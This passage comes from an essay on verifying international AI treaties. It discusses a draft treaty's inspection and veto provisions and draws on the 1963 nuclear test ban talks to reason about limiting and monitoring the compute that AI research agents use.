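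Sabotage is also hard to attribute. Chips and cooling systems fail on their own, so a state whose training run crashes may suspect an attack when there was none, or blame the wrong country for a real one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires any state that takes "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, to explain publicly what it targeted and what would make it stop. The draft makes force a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies, and a government that thinks it has days to prevent a rival's lasting dominance will probably invoke that exception.

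Another weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centers, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that at first has only those two members. The veto might make the treaty easier to sign, and using it would look suspicious, but a blocked inspection would leave the original suspicion unresolved.

### The lesson of the test ban

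*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a similar choice that the United States and the Soviet Union faced in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually signed a ban that left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

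Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. A simple example suggests that the gap between them may have mattered less than it seemed. Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one of them is a test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven have a 7% chance. If better instruments cut the suspicious events to 20, three visits would have a 15% chance, more than double that of the seven visits Washington wanted with 100 events.

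The same reasoning applies to the 20 challenge inspections a year that Scher and colleagues would allow in each country. If power sensors and audits produced 1,000 unexplained alarms, 20 visits would settle very few of them. Better records would probably resolve more alarms than a larger team of inspectors would.

Large pre-training runs are easier to verify than research use, which poses the same problem that underground nuclear tests did. Negotiators who insisted on near-perfect verification would be tempted to leave research use out of an agreement, and developers would then be free to continue it. The superpowers later limited underground tests too, agreeing in 1974 to a 150-kiloton cap. A cap on the computing that AI agents use for research could work similarly, since inspectors might miss small projects but notice a very large one.

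Drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley notes that monitoring access that reassures one state can also expose the other's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in a later crisis. States can hide more to protect themselves, but this increases uncertainty. Using better AI to analyse what remains visible helps them detect more cheating while also revealing more secrets. Domestic opponents can then cite any remaining uncertainty to demand even more access.

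Daley examines a more modest bargain, in which states continue to develop AI but warn each other about large training runs and allow each other to monitor them. They could extend this to research use by announcing when a company gives a new model to its research agents and how much computing the agents will have. A rival would then learn of the change while it still had time to ask questions, and could more easily recognise an undeclared change as a breach. But such warnings appeal to both sides only while neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a state that believes it is about to gain a permanent lead has little reason to warn its rival.
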